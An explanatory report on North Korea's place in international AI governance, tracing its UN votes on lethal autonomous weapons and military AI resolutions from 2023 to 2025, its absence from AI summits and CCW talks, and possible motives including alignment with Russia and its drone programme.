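# North Korea's position in international AI governance and its 2024 UN vote on autonomous weapons

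## Where AI rules are discussed, and where North Korea takes part

On 2 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, on lethal autonomous weapons systems, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Russia and North Korea voted against it. The roll call, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), lists North Korea under its official name, the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK).

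An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents usually add "lethal", hence the abbreviation LAWS. According to the UN press summary of the session, *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to these weapons and expressed concern about an emerging arms race. The resolution does not prohibit the weapons and is not binding on states.

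North Korea has published little about why it opposed the text or about its views on AI rules in general. Researchers have to infer its position from which meetings its diplomats attend, how they vote, what they say and what outside monitors report. Attendance is the easiest of these to check, but a state may be absent from a meeting because it chose not to come or because it was not invited.

### Summits, UN bodies and treaty bodies

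Governments discuss rules for AI at summits, in UN bodies and in treaty bodies. The host of a summit decides whom to invite, and the participants usually finish with a declaration that has political but no legal force. Examples include the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started the same year.

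UN bodies such as the General Assembly are open to all 193 member states, however isolated, and each state has one vote. In treaty bodies, only the states that have joined the treaty, known as its parties, take part in decisions. Other states can often attend and speak as observers.

### How a General Assembly text is adopted

Disarmament resolutions start as drafts in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, where every member state has a seat. One or more states put forward a draft, others co-sponsor it, and the committee votes. An approved draft becomes a resolution only if the plenary, the full Assembly, then votes for it. Austria put forward the draft of resolution 79/62 with 27 co-sponsors, and the committee approved it on 5 November 2024, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) recounts. The plenary adopted it four weeks later.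 The same states vote both times, so the results tend to be similar, though a delegation can change its vote or miss one of the two.

Any state can ask for a separate vote on one paragraph before the vote on the whole text. Such votes are common. On 2 December the plenary dealt with 72 First Committee texts and took nearly 200 recorded votes. It voted separately on 19 paragraphs of resolution 79/62 and kept all of them. Delegations may also give a short statement of their reasons, called an explanation of vote.

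The Assembly adopts a text without a vote when no government asks for one on the text as a whole. Diplomats call this consensus, but it does not mean that every government fully supports the text. A government can dislike part of it, fail to get that part removed, and still let the whole pass. On the same day, according to the United Nations summary, the Assembly adopted a resolution on improvised explosive devices without a vote, but only after separate votes on six of its paragraphs.

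### The summits

The British government planned the Bletchley summit as a small meeting. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described a gathering of "a small number of countries", together with academics, companies and civil society groups that had already worked on the subject. Matt Clifford, a leading organiser, expected around 100 attendees and a far shorter invitation list than a UN climate conference, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023).

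The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the British hosts. China and South Korea are on the list, but North Korea, Russia and most other UN members are not. The UK government later reported to Parliament that 28 governments had signed the summit's declaration.

South Korea then co-hosted the next AI summit, in May 2024, and the second REAIM summit that September. The REAIM summit produced a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, which 63 states supported, according to South Korea's statement *First Committee of the 79th Session of the UN General Assembly*.

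| Meeting | What is on record | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Russia not invited | No known participation |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Official list: 27 governments and the host | Not on the list |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Ministerial statement by 27 states and the EU | Not a signatory |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint with 63 supporting states; Russia not invited | No known participation |
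| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Final statement by about 60 signatories | Not a signatory |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Third summit in the series, in Spain | No known participation |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Fourth AI summit, with India as host | No known participation |

The evidence for the entries in the last column varies in strength. Bletchley is the only meeting for which a host's list of attendees settles whether North Korea took part. A list of signatories can leave out governments that attended without signing, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. The entries for New Delhi and the REAIM meetings rest only on the lack of any known North Korean delegation.

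North Korea's absence does not amount to a boycott. The most likely explanation is that the hosts never considered inviting it, in which case its absence reflects their choices more than Pyongyang's. No invitation to North Korea, or request from it to attend, has come to light. An invitation to the REAIM summits would have been surprising, because South Korea, which has never signed a peace treaty with the North, helped to found them. The organisers left out even Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, in 2023 and 2024. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that critics fault these initiatives for not including all states. It adds that meetings on the United States' political declaration on military AI are open only to states that have endorsed it.

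### The UN's texts on civilian AI

North Korea can take part in the UN's own work on civilian AI without being invited. It is a member of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, whose General Conference adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It also had a seat in the General Assembly when that body adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the work on resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China led the work on 78/311, on helping poorer countries build their capacity in AI.

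In August 2025 the Assembly created two standing arrangements through resolution 79/325, again without a vote. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all member states. The first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026.

North Korea let these texts pass without a vote, but that is weak evidence that it supports them. To oppose one, it would have had to call for a vote and lose, over a resolution that is not binding. The three Assembly resolutions also exclude military AI, so a government could accept them in full and still reject limits on weapons. Sponsoring a draft or speaking at the Dialogue would be better evidence of support, because a delegation has to decide to do it. Whether North Korea has done either is unconfirmed.

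### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Most of the detailed work on autonomous weapons has taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1981. The law of war has general rules against indiscriminate attacks and against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and the CCW applies these two rules to particular weapons through five protocols. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Many governments want another protocol on autonomous weapons.

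The parties began holding expert meetings on the subject in 2014, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue them. Blanchard and Goussac write that the group adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019, including that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons. Since 2024 the group has worked on a "rolling text", a draft of provisionally agreed wording that delegations review at each session. The parties have instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). The group meets for ten days a year and decides by consensus.

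The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party's objection is enough to prevent a decision, whereas the General Assembly can always fall back on a vote. On the opening day of the CCW review conference in November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol earlier in the week, but that by half past three in the morning on the last night, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the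 mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News reported the same outcome.

North Korea has no such power to block because it is not a party to the CCW. The March 2025 version of *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists North Korea among the UN members outside the treaty. An older table from the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD), *Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, shows no signature, ratification or accession by North Korea for any part of the CCW. The treaty had 128 parties in both March 2025 and November 2026, so there is no sign that North Korea has joined since.

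North Korea is outside the CCW, like several other states, including Indonesia, Iran, Kenya and Malaysia. Belarus and Russia, the two states that voted with it in December 2024, are both parties. When they argue for keeping autonomous weapons in the CCW, they are defending a forum in which each holds a veto. North Korea would have to accede to the treaty to have one.

North Korea could still attend the expert group, which is open to states outside the treaty. The participant list of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) includes Egypt and Sudan, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and four states with no formal tie to it: Haiti, Iran, Mozambique and Myanmar. Iran sent a diplomat from its Geneva mission and two experts from its defence ministry. North Korea sent nobody, and it was also absent from the one-day meeting of the parties in November 2025, where the observers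 were Armenia, Azerbaijan, Myanmar, Thailand and Vanuatu.

North Korea may have attended meetings other than these two. Still, its absence from the expert group is better evidence of a lack of interest than its absence from Bletchley, because attending the expert group did not require a host's invitation. North Korea already has diplomats in Geneva, so a lack of them does not explain its absence. It is one of the 65 members of the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in the city, where Pakistan proposed in 2023 that members continue discussing military AI and autonomous weapons. However, dozens of other states outside the CCW also skip the expert group, and observers gain little by attending. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, held an online consultation for observers in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Chair of Group of Governmental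 Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations* (2026). But observers can only comment on a text that the parties will accept or reject.

Resolution 79/62 gave states in this position a better chance to take part by calling for informal consultations on autonomous weapons, which were held in New York in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* described them as the first such talks to include all states. In a speech briefing the delegates, in den Bosch welcomed those "new to the process" (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). North Korea could take part without an invitation or a treaty. Whether it did is unconfirmed, but it had voted against the resolution that set up the talks. That vote is closer to a deliberate choice than any absence from a summit, although a vote on a whole resolution does not show which part a government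 objects to.

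## How North Korea has voted on military AI since 2023

### What resolution 79/62 contains

Resolution 79/62 has 16 preamble paragraphs that give background and reasons, and 12 operative paragraphs in which the General Assembly decides, requests or recommends something. In the preamble, the Assembly says that the international law that applies to autonomous weapons includes the UN Charter, international humanitarian law (the law of war), human rights law and international criminal law. It also reaffirms the existing rule that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law.

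The risks listed are an arms race, worse conflicts and humanitarian crises, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and escalation, and the spread of the weapons to non-state groups and other unauthorised recipients. Another paragraph says that new technologies could also help protect civilians in some circumstances.

Most of the operative part is about where governments should discuss the subject. The Assembly backs the CCW expert group in Geneva and asks it to finish "preferably by the end of 2025". It also encourages all member states to consider attending as observers and joining the treaty, which North Korea has not joined. The main new step was two days of informal consultations in New York, which were to be open to the Red Cross, scientists, companies and campaigners as well as governments. Delegates were to discuss a report by the UN Secretary-General that collected governments'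 views, including proposals the Geneva group had not examined in detail.

The resolution neither bans autonomous weapons nor opens talks on a treaty. It comes closest in a paragraph that notes, but does not endorse, the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a binding agreement with a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. North Korea could therefore keep its freedom to develop autonomous weapons without opposing the resolution.

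### The votes of November and December 2024

The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the committee's report, *General and complete disarmament* (UN General Assembly, 2024). China, India, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and Ukraine abstained, as did the eastern European NATO members Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and South Korea voted in favour.

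The same three states opposed the text in the plenary on 2 December. Abstentions rose to 15 because Fiji, which had voted in favour in committee, abstained, as did Nicaragua, which had no recorded committee vote on the whole text.

North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons twice, four weeks apart, so a delegate's mistake is an unlikely explanation. It could have withheld its support by abstaining, as China and Iran did.

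### From abstention to opposition

In December 2023, North Korea abstained on Resolution 78/241, the General Assembly's first on autonomous weapons, and Russia voted against it. The resolution requested the Secretary-General's report that the New York consultations later discussed. The table compares North Korea's votes on whole texts with those of four other states.

| Plenary vote | For–against–abstaining | North Korea | Russia | Belarus | China | United States |
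|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Abstain | No | No | Abstain | Yes |
| 79/62, autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | No | No | No | Abstain | Yes |
| 79/239, military AI, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Probably no | Probably no | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 80/57, autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | No | No | No | Abstain | No |
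| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | No | No | Abstain | Probably yes | No |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | No | No | Not against | Not against | No |

The 2023 entries for Belarus, China and the United States are less certain because they come from the committee vote. The two opponents of resolution 79/239 were most likely North Korea and Russia, an inference from their opposition to its successor a year later. States marked "not against" were not among the nine opponents, but may have voted in favour, abstained or not voted.

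North Korea was the only new opponent of the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, a year in which support for it grew. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists five states that opposed the 2023 draft in committee: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. A year later India abstained, and Mali and Niger voted in favour. The United Arab Emirates went from abstaining to voting in favour. Plenary votes in favour rose from 152 to 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

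The resolution's text also changed, from asking for a report in 2023 to setting up talks outside the CCW in 2024. A government could move from abstaining to voting against because it disliked the talks, even if its general view of autonomous weapons had not changed. The votes on single paragraphs can be used to partly test that explanation.

### The three texts of December 2025

North Korea voted against all three texts on military AI that the UN General Assembly put to a vote on 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the countries that voted against each.

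Resolution 80/57, on autonomous weapons, went further than its predecessor by asking the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". North Korea was one of six states that voted against it, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, Russia and the United States. The earlier committee vote, on 6 November, was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

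North Korea voted against autonomous weapons rules in both 2024 and 2025, but the countries voting with it changed. In 2024 it voted with Russia and Russia's closest ally. In 2025 they were joined by the United States, which has no diplomatic relations with North Korea and had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024. Israel, which had abstained in 2024, also voted against.

The second text, on military uses of AI in general, set up informal exchanges among states in Geneva. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, while Belarus abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the committee count as 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. South Korea and the Netherlands sponsor this text each year, so it is unclear whether North Korea objects to the content, its sponsors or both.

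In the third text the Assembly demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control and oversight of the systems through which governments command these weapons, including systems that use AI. Nine states voted against the text: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not acknowledge its own.

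This vote is the weakest evidence of North Korea's views on AI. Its opposition was ordinary for a nuclear-armed state, which may reject any Assembly demand about its command systems whether or not it intends to let software make decisions. With 44 abstentions, the text also had much weaker support than the other two.

### The votes of 2026

In autumn 2026 the First Committee again approved a text on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in 2025 and two more than in 2024. The numbers of votes against and abstentions are unconfirmed, as is North Korea's vote.

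The South Korean–Dutch text on military AI also passed for a third year, the South Korean government reported in early November (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). North Korea's vote on it is unconfirmed too.

The plenary had begun to act on security texts by 4 December, when CGTN's Korean-language report *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) described the adoption of a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology. Whether it had voted on autonomous weapons by then is unconfirmed, so the latest confirmed North Korean votes on military AI are those of December 2025.

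### North Korea and Russia, paragraph by paragraph

The committee voted separately on 19 of the 28 paragraphs in the draft of resolution 79/62 before voting on the whole text. The UN General Assembly report lists the votes by country, so North Korea's vote on each of those paragraphs can be compared with Russia's.

| Paragraphs | Subject | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble 1 | Recalls resolution 78/241 | No | Abstain |
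| Preamble 2 | International law applies | Abstain | No vote recorded |
| Preamble 3 and 4 | Concerns and risks | Abstain | No vote recorded |
| Preamble 9 | Human Rights Council resolution on military technology | No | No vote recorded |
| Preamble 10 | Conferences in several countries, including the 2024 Seoul summit | No | No |
| Preamble 11 and 12 | Work of UN bodies, the Red Cross, civil society and the Secretary-General | Abstain | No vote recorded |
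| Preamble 13 | Secretary-General's calls for a binding agreement | No | Abstain |
| Preamble 15 | Inclusive discussion and the role of the Assembly | Abstain | No vote recorded |
| Operative 1 and 2 | Secretary-General's report and governments' submissions | Abstain | No vote recorded |
| Operative 6 | Need for a comprehensive approach | Abstain | No vote recorded |
| Operative 7 to 11 | Consultations in New York | No | Abstain |
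| Operative 12 | Subject returns to the agenda in 2025 | No | Abstain |

The committee voted 146 to 1, with 9 abstentions, to keep the first paragraph of the preamble, which only recalls resolution 78/241. Russia cast the only vote against, while North Korea abstained, along with Belarus and China. Russia and North Korea had voted the same way on the 2023 resolution itself. North Korea's delegation was not simply following Russia's, or it would also have voted against the paragraph.

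Across the 19 paragraphs, Russia voted against 10 and abstained on 9. North Korea voted against 1, abstained on 8 and has no recorded vote on the other 10. North Korea cast the same vote as Russia only once, while Belarus did so 17 times. China abstained on all 19, matching eight of North Korea's nine recorded votes.

The ten missing votes are hard to interpret because a delegation has no recorded vote either if it was absent or if it chose not to take part. North Korea voted intermittently. It opposed preambular paragraph 10, has no recorded vote on 11 and 12, and abstained on 13. A delegate who had left the room would more likely have missed one unbroken stretch, so selective participation is the better explanation. Vietnam's record has similar gaps. Russia opposed every paragraph on which North Korea voted, which suggests that North Korea's diplomats paid attention to the disputed passages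 even though they took a milder line than Russia.

North Korea did not vote in favour of any paragraph. Only India voted against the statement that international law applies to autonomous weapons, while Russia and South Korea abstained. The voting lists are therefore not evidence that North Korea rejects that statement.

North Korea abstained on the five paragraphs that set up the New York consultations. Belarus, Poland and Russia voted against all five, and Israel joined them on one. Canada, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea also abstained on all five but still voted for the resolution as a whole. Abstaining was a mild reservation that many governments shared, which suggests that the consultations were not the only reason North Korea turned against the resolution.

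The one paragraph that North Korea opposed acknowledges conferences held in the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Austria and South Korea. The reference to South Korea was new, because the REAIM summit in Seoul took place in September 2024, after the Assembly had adopted its 2023 resolution. North Korea may plausibly have objected to that reference, but the paragraph also covers the three other conferences, and Belarus, Iran, Russia and Syria opposed it too. Iran and Syria then abstained on the whole draft, so disliking the paragraph did not oblige a government to reject the rest. Something else must have moved North Korea from abstention to opposition on the final vote.

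### What followed in New York and Geneva

Ninety-six states attended the New York consultations of May 2025. Whether North Korea attended is unconfirmed, but its absence would prove little, because about half of the UN's members stayed away.

The expert group in Geneva missed the Assembly's preferred deadline by about eight months. On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had agreed on the group's text. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text, which was not yet public, as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross warned at the time about "unconstrained development and use" of autonomous weapons.

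The figure of 128 matches the number of parties to the CCW, which decide by consensus. It is best read as the treaty's membership, since it does not show how many governments spoke in favour. North Korea is not a party, so it is not one of the 128. Russia and Belarus are parties, and neither blocked the text.

The agreement soon stopped looking like a sign of Russian flexibility. At the CCW review conference that November, Russia was still stalling as the deadline approached on the 20th, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as the opponents of the talks. Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the final agreement's weak wording to opposition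 from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

Israel, Russia and the United States had all voted against resolution 80/57 in New York a year before. Their votes were a good guide to how they would act in Geneva, where each could hold up a decision. North Korea had also voted against the resolution but could not hold up a decision in Geneva, so its opposition played no part in the weaker outcome in November 2026.

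### What the votes can show

North Korea moved from abstaining in 2023 to voting against in 2024, and it opposed all three texts in 2025. The votes on individual paragraphs add some detail about how strongly it objected, but the voting record does not show its reasons.

North Korea's opposition may not be specific to AI. According to the United Nations summary, on the day the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, North Korea and Russia also voted together against texts on weapons of mass destruction in outer space, chemical weapons and steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. In committee that autumn, North Korea supported a Russian draft on strengthening arms control treaties. North Korea often sides with Russia on disarmament, so it could have done the same on autonomous weapons without forming much of a view about the technology.

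Yet North Korea does not always vote as Russia does. In November 2024 it opposed an American text on compliance with disarmament agreements, alongside Iran and Syria, while Russia and Belarus abstained. Its votes on the paragraphs of resolution 79/62 differed from Russia's even more clearly. Those votes could mean that North Korea had its own objections, or that it wanted to support Russia in the final vote without taking the trouble to oppose each paragraph.

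## What North Korea and Russia have said, and how to explain the vote

There is no known North Korean explanation of its vote on resolution 79/62. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the First Committee, lists the speakers on each draft in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*. It lists ten delegations under autonomous weapons, including China, India, Iran and Israel, but not North Korea. It lists Russia but not North Korea under that year's draft on military AI, although they were the only two countries that opposed the draft.

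That autumn, North Korea's diplomats explained their votes on two nuclear disarmament drafts, made a statement on the nuclear test ban treaty, and were among the delegations that requested votes on all three texts. Russia and Israel requested the votes on autonomous weapons. This suggests that Pyongyang focused on nuclear questions and considered autonomous weapons a minor matter.

North Korea probably gave no reason for its vote, but this is unconfirmed. The list omits Russia, which explained its vote on autonomous weapons on 6 November 2024, the day after the committee voted, so the list could also be missing a North Korean statement. Only the UN's verbatim records of the committee's meetings can show whether North Korea gave a reason.

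### North Korea's statements at the UN

In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Kim Son Gyong spoke at the General Assembly's annual debate, to which North Korea had not sent a senior diplomat since 2018. According to Newsday (2025), Kim said that the country would never give up its nuclear weapons and criticised American military exercises with South Korea and Japan. The article contains nothing about AI, though it could have left out a passing remark.

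The full texts of two speeches in the First Committee the following month are better evidence. Ambassador Kim Song spoke on 16 October 2025, three weeks before the committee voted on that year's autonomous weapons draft. *Statement by H.E. Mr. Kim Song* (2025) does not mention AI, autonomous weapons, drones or cyber rules. In most of it, he accuses the United States of seeking military supremacy and defends North Korea's nuclear arsenal. Near the end, in a sentence where he could easily have included autonomous weapons, he says North Korea opposes biological and chemical weapons and the "militarization and weaponization of outer space".

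Rim Mu Song, who heads the foreign ministry's department for international organisations, spoke about regional security on 28 October. His speech, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Rim Mu Song* (2025), does not mention AI either. It mentions cyberspace once, in a complaint that the United States had added "the domains of space and cyberspace" to its exercises against North Korea. He did not discuss what rules should apply in cyberspace.

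Kim Son Gyong returned to the General Assembly in September 2026. *In a relatively mild speech, North Korea uses UN platform to lament* (Anthony, 2026) described the speech as mild by Pyongyang's standards. Kim praised multilateralism but blamed the UN's "functional paralysis" on the "high-handedness and unilateralism of a handful of countries". *北 "핵보유국 지위 되돌릴 수 없어"* (2026), from the South Korean news site iNews24, reported that Kim also complained that the United States was placing missiles and drones around the Korean peninsula. As far as these reports show, Kim did not propose limits on drones or mention AI.

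Hours later, state media published a foreign ministry memorandum about the global nuclear order. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea blames US for 'worse crisis' in nuclear order* (2026), the ministry accused the United States of spreading nuclear weapons and withdrawing from arms control agreements. Whether North Korean delegates mentioned AI in the First Committee in 2024 or 2026 is unconfirmed.

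### Russia's case against the resolution

Russia's delegate set out the country's reasons in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). Supporters of the resolution have answers to the main points, although most come from separate speeches and submissions, not from a direct exchange with Russia.

Russia objected mainly to the forum. It called the CCW "the only optimal one" for the subject because the expert group in Geneva includes all the key states that develop the technology and balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests. A year earlier, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023), Russia had also insisted on keeping the group's rule of consensus. In Russia's view, the sponsors were using inclusiveness as a pretext for starting a "parallel discussion track" in New York.

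Austria, the lead sponsor, denies that the two forums compete. In its submission to the Secretary-General under resolution 79/239, Austria praised the expert group's work and called the General Assembly's efforts "complementary". It again welcomed the group's progress when it introduced the 2025 draft. Resolution 79/62 also backs the Geneva group, which supports Austria's account. But Russia's suspicion had some basis, because Austria also wants a binding treaty, and talks in New York could become an alternative route to one if Geneva fails.

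Other governments shared Russia's preference for Geneva but did not vote against the resolutions. The United States told the committee in 2023 that the CCW was "a uniquely appropriate forum" and that it opposed any parallel process, but it supported the resolutions that year and in 2024. India abstained in 2024, arguing that the expert group was already dealing with the full range of concerns (India's mission to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster 79 UNGA First Committee*, 2024).

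Russia also argued that consultations in New York would repeat the work done in Geneva. It saw no "added value" in them, because the expert group already covers legal, technical and military questions, and it warned that a second set of talks could make agreement harder. Stop Killer Robots (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, replied in its statement to the committee that the new talks could cover ethics, human rights, international criminal law and uses outside armed conflict. Uses outside armed conflict would be a real addition, because the CCW is about weapons in war and does not cover their use by police. The expert group still agreed on a text in September 2026, after the New York talks of May 2025, though it is impossible to know whether those talks helped.

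Russia added that a more inclusive forum was unnecessary, since the expert group is open to states outside the treaty and to other organisations. Its conduct a week later weakened that argument. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the CCW parties had to hold their annual meeting of 13–15 November 2024 informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if they restricted observers.

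Russia also objected in the statement that the resolution dwells on the dangers of autonomous weapons. It argued that these weapons can be more effective than human operators and make fewer errors, and that any discussion should weigh their advantages and disadvantages. In 2023 it had mentioned uses in defence, counter-terrorism and dealing with mines. The resolution has only one paragraph on the benefit of protecting civilians and a longer list of risks, so Russia was right about the emphasis, but the sponsors had not ignored the benefits.

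Russia argued that existing international law, including the law of war, fully covers autonomous weapons and does not need to be adapted. It opposed "artificial prohibitions" and deadlines, and it denied that ethics or human rights could by themselves justify a ban. Austria counters that governments need a legal framework "with clear red lines".

Acheson (2024), in *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, pointed out that Russia took the opposite position on space weapons in the same session, calling it unacceptable for states merely to reaffirm "already existing international legal norms". This inconsistency makes Russia's argument look opportunistic, but it does not show that existing law is inadequate for autonomous weapons. Resolution 79/62 created no new law, so Russia was in effect arguing against a treaty that might follow.

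Russia had a smaller complaint about wording, because the draft switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". Iran had also objected in 2023 that the draft did not define the weapons clearly, and it did not want the Assembly to acknowledge an event that had deliberately excluded some member states. North Korea may have had this second objection to the paragraph on the Seoul summit and other conferences, the only paragraph it opposed in 2024.

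Russia's central argument does not suit North Korea, because North Korea has no veto in Geneva. By voting against the resolution, North Korea opposed talks in the one forum where it would have had a full seat, so either it did not value the seat or another consideration mattered more.

### Alignment with Russia

North Korea cast its vote while its relations with Moscow were rapidly improving. Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a Treaty on Comprehensive Strategic Partnership in Pyongyang on 19 June 2024. Under Article 4, if an invasion puts one country at war, the other must provide military and other assistance without delay. The two governments also promised to consult and cooperate in international organisations, including the UN.

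Article 10 of the treaty calls for exchanges and joint research in science and technology, including space, biology, peaceful nuclear energy, artificial intelligence and information technology. This places AI among the subjects of civilian cooperation. The article contains no common position on autonomous weapons and no promise to vote together, and it is not evidence that any joint AI project exists.

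Alignment with Russia fits the timing of the vote better than the other possible explanations. North Korea abstained on the first autonomous weapons resolution in December 2023, signed the treaty with Russia six months later, and voted with Russia in November 2024. By then it was supplying Russia with troops and ammunition for the war against Ukraine. Russia had also done North Korea a large favour in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on it.

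North Korea also voted with Russia against a draft resolution that asked for governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists them as the only two opponents in committee on 6 November 2024. Belarus, Iran and Syria, which often vote with Russia, abstained.

Some facts fit less well with the idea that North Korea voted simply out of loyalty to Russia. Kim Jong Un met Putin in Russia in September 2023, three months before North Korea abstained on a resolution that Russia opposed. The treaty took effect on 4 December 2024, two days after the plenary vote, so it was not in force at either vote that year. North Korea's milder votes on the separate paragraphs also count against this idea, though the final vote attracts far more attention and matters more as a show of solidarity.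 There is no evidence that Russia asked for North Korea's vote.

### North Korea's interest in military drones

North Korea has a military reason to avoid limits on autonomous weapons. State media first showed its exploding attack drones in August 2024, and Kim Jong Un ordered their mass production on 14 November, between the committee and plenary votes. In March 2025 state media reported a test of attack drones equipped with AI, and Kim said that unmanned equipment and AI should have top priority in modernising the armed forces. He emphasised AI again at another drone test that September. Pyongyang's complaint about American drones at the General Assembly in September 2026 shows that it also sees the technology as a threat. The drone programme could explain why North Korea's position hardened after 2023, but the resolution would not have restricted it, and state media reports do not establish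 that the drones can choose their own targets. The United States and South Korea voted in favour in 2024 despite having advanced weapons industries. North Korea also abstained on the paragraph about a binding agreement, which it would more likely have opposed if protecting its drones had been the main motive.

### Opposition to Western-backed texts

North Korea may simply have voted against another disarmament text that Western governments supported. Its officials openly urge such opposition. In October 2025, Kim Song called on other countries to "thoroughly oppose and reject the hegemonic acts of the U.S. and the West". North Korea has also voted against resolutions whose stated aims it claims to share. It says it opposes weapons in outer space, but in December 2024 it voted against a text the United States had presented on keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit.

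North Korea may have cast that vote because it shared Russia's objection. According to Acheson, Russia objected that the space text covered only weapons of mass destruction and left room for other weapons. North Korea's vote against the chemical weapons resolution on the same day is even easier to explain. The United Nations summary shows that the text condemned the use of chemical weapons in Malaysia, where attackers killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother with a nerve agent in 2017. The votes may therefore reflect separate objections rather than a habit.

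The list of sponsors does not suggest a Western initiative on autonomous weapons either. Austria's partners on the UN General Assembly draft of October 2024 included Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka, but not the United States, Japan or South Korea. North Korea also voted against the 2025 draft, even though Cuba and Venezuela, both on friendly terms with Pyongyang, co-sponsored it.

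In 2025, North Korea again voted against the texts on autonomous weapons and military AI, this time alongside the United States, so it does not automatically take the opposite side from Washington. The American delegation rejected the military AI text as a step on the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance, the Arms Control Association reported. North Korea is not known to have made that argument.

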